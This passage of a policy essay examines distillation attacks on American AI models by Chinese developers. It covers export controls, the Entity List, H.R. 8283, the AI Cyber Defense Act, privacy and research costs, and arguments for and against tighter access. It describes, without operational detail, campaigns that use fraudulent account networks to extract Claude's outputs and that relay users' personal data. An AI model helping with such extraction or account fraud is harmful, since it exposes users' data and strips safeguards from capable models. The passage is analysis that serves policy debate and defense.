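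An obvious measure would be to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Uren.

The Entity List might not have achieved much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on it in January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu nevertheless ran its campaign against Claude in 2026, and that NIST called its newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Just Security acknowledges that listed companies can rent computing power abroad or set up new subsidiaries within weeks. It treats listing as a first step. If necessary, the next would be a ban on renting American cloud computing to the companies,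 and eventually sanctions that block their property.

Chip export controls can limit what a developer does with a rival's answers after it has collected them. Collecting answers takes few chips and fine-tuning on them takes a moderate number, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning uses more computing than any other part of training after pretraining. Distillation also weakens the controls, because a developer that starts from a rival's answers needs less computing to reach a given ability. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls this a loophole in the controls.

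Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger. The chip controls are also incomplete. Just Security cites a senior US official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips, and reports that in January the US government relaxed its policy on selling certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* asks the White House to address distillation and chip access together, which makes sense if each affects how much the other matters.

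The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), introduced in the House on April 15. According to Just Security, it would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models, which networks had supplied the accounts, and what the effects were. The government would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to impose sanctions.

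Just Security defends that discretion because a threat that the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. But the discretion also lets a president who wants good relations with Beijing do nothing, as the episode in June suggests. The assessment may be the most valuable part of the bill, because it would have to examine the role of distillation in Chinese companies' development, which no public evidence has established.

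The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, and Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. It had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is more modest. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that it would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on. Representative George Whitesides, one of the sponsors, describes the aim as gaining time to build safeguards. Voluntary standards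 could help a small company that has never looked for account networks, but they would add less at Anthropic or OpenAI, which have been fighting distillers for some time.

### Costs to privacy, research and competition

To detect distillers, a provider has to keep and examine customers' requests. Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can see, describing an engineer who was building a police surveillance system and an employee who had uploaded the plans of a company's main AI program. Both thought they were using DeepSeek. Many people will be glad that Anthropic found these cases, but records like these would also expose a journalist or a lawyer. Identity checks give the provider additional documents that a thief could steal.

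Distillers harm privacy too. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's customers probably did not know that another company was receiving their requests. Monitoring for distillation therefore protects some people's data, but it requires the provider to examine all users' data. Short retention periods and limits on what staff may read would make monitoring less intrusive, but they would also make a slow distillation campaign harder to detect.

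The risk for researchers lies in how the law defines the offense. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports H.R. 8283 in principle but objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. Companies can change their terms at any time, so they could in effect change what counts as an offense. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a proposed alternative that would cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. It also describes calls to protect safety research and open-source work explicitly, and to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation.

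These are good amendments. Javaheri and colleagues had to collect closed models' answers and train student models on them to show that some defenses fail.

American businesses would bear some of the competitive harm. Many build products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that full sanctions would raise hard questions about their payments, hosting and licenses. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. Vetting also gives an AI company power over potential competitors, because the company decides who may use its strongest model. If a start-up that trains its own models failed the vetting, outsiders couldn't tell whether the provider had a good security reason or was excluding a rival. Allowing appeals to someone other than the provider would help.

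### Tighten access, prepare for diffusion, or distrust the alarm?

People who want tighter access argue that distillers gain a lot and risk almost nothing. A banned account costs little to replace, so Just Security concludes that technical defenses can't deter anyone and that only governments can impose serious consequences. Representative Pat Harrigan, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, worries that China may choose to stay 6 to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake American companies when they run out of money.

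The case for imposing penalties is good, but it is less clear that the United States can impose enough of them. Just Security itself warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the administration has already backed away from one confrontation. Harrigan's scenario assumes that a country can follow cheaply for years and then lead. Distillation does little to prepare a developer to lead, because a leader has no stronger teacher model to copy.

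Uren doubts that enforcement can succeed. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for the same gray-market access as AI companies, so the market would survive even if every distiller left. Uren doesn't welcome this result, but it suggests that governments should plan for capabilities to spread and work harder to limit the damage. In cybersecurity, that would mean using the strongest models to find and repair flaws before open-weight models can exploit them.

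The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks this fall used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Changes to Claude's or ChatGPT's safeguards cannot affect a model that people have already downloaded.

It makes sense to prepare for capabilities to spread, and keeping weights and training data closed gives defenders the months they need to do so. Preparation works better in software, where a company can send out a fix overnight, than in biology, where a country can't be confident of immunizing its population against a new disease within six months. The argument for restricting access is therefore strongest in biology, where defenses are slow and the knowledge is specific enough to withhold, and weakest for general reasoning, which a company displays in nearly everything it sells.

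Other critics think the alarm serves American companies. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls and as a sign of American unease about China's open-source models. These critics are partly right, because the accusers have commercial motives and a rule against unauthorized distillation would protect their revenue whether or not it made anyone safer.

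Those motives don't disprove the fraud. Stealing credentials and relaying customer data would be wrong in any industry, and a highly capable model without safeguards is dangerous whoever made it. A policy designed for safety would apply the same tests to every open-weight release, including American ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would also include an independent review of accusers' evidence. H.R. 8283 covers only attacks on American models by foreign entities, so it can't serve as that policy, and supporters who defend it mainly on safety grounds overstate what it would do.
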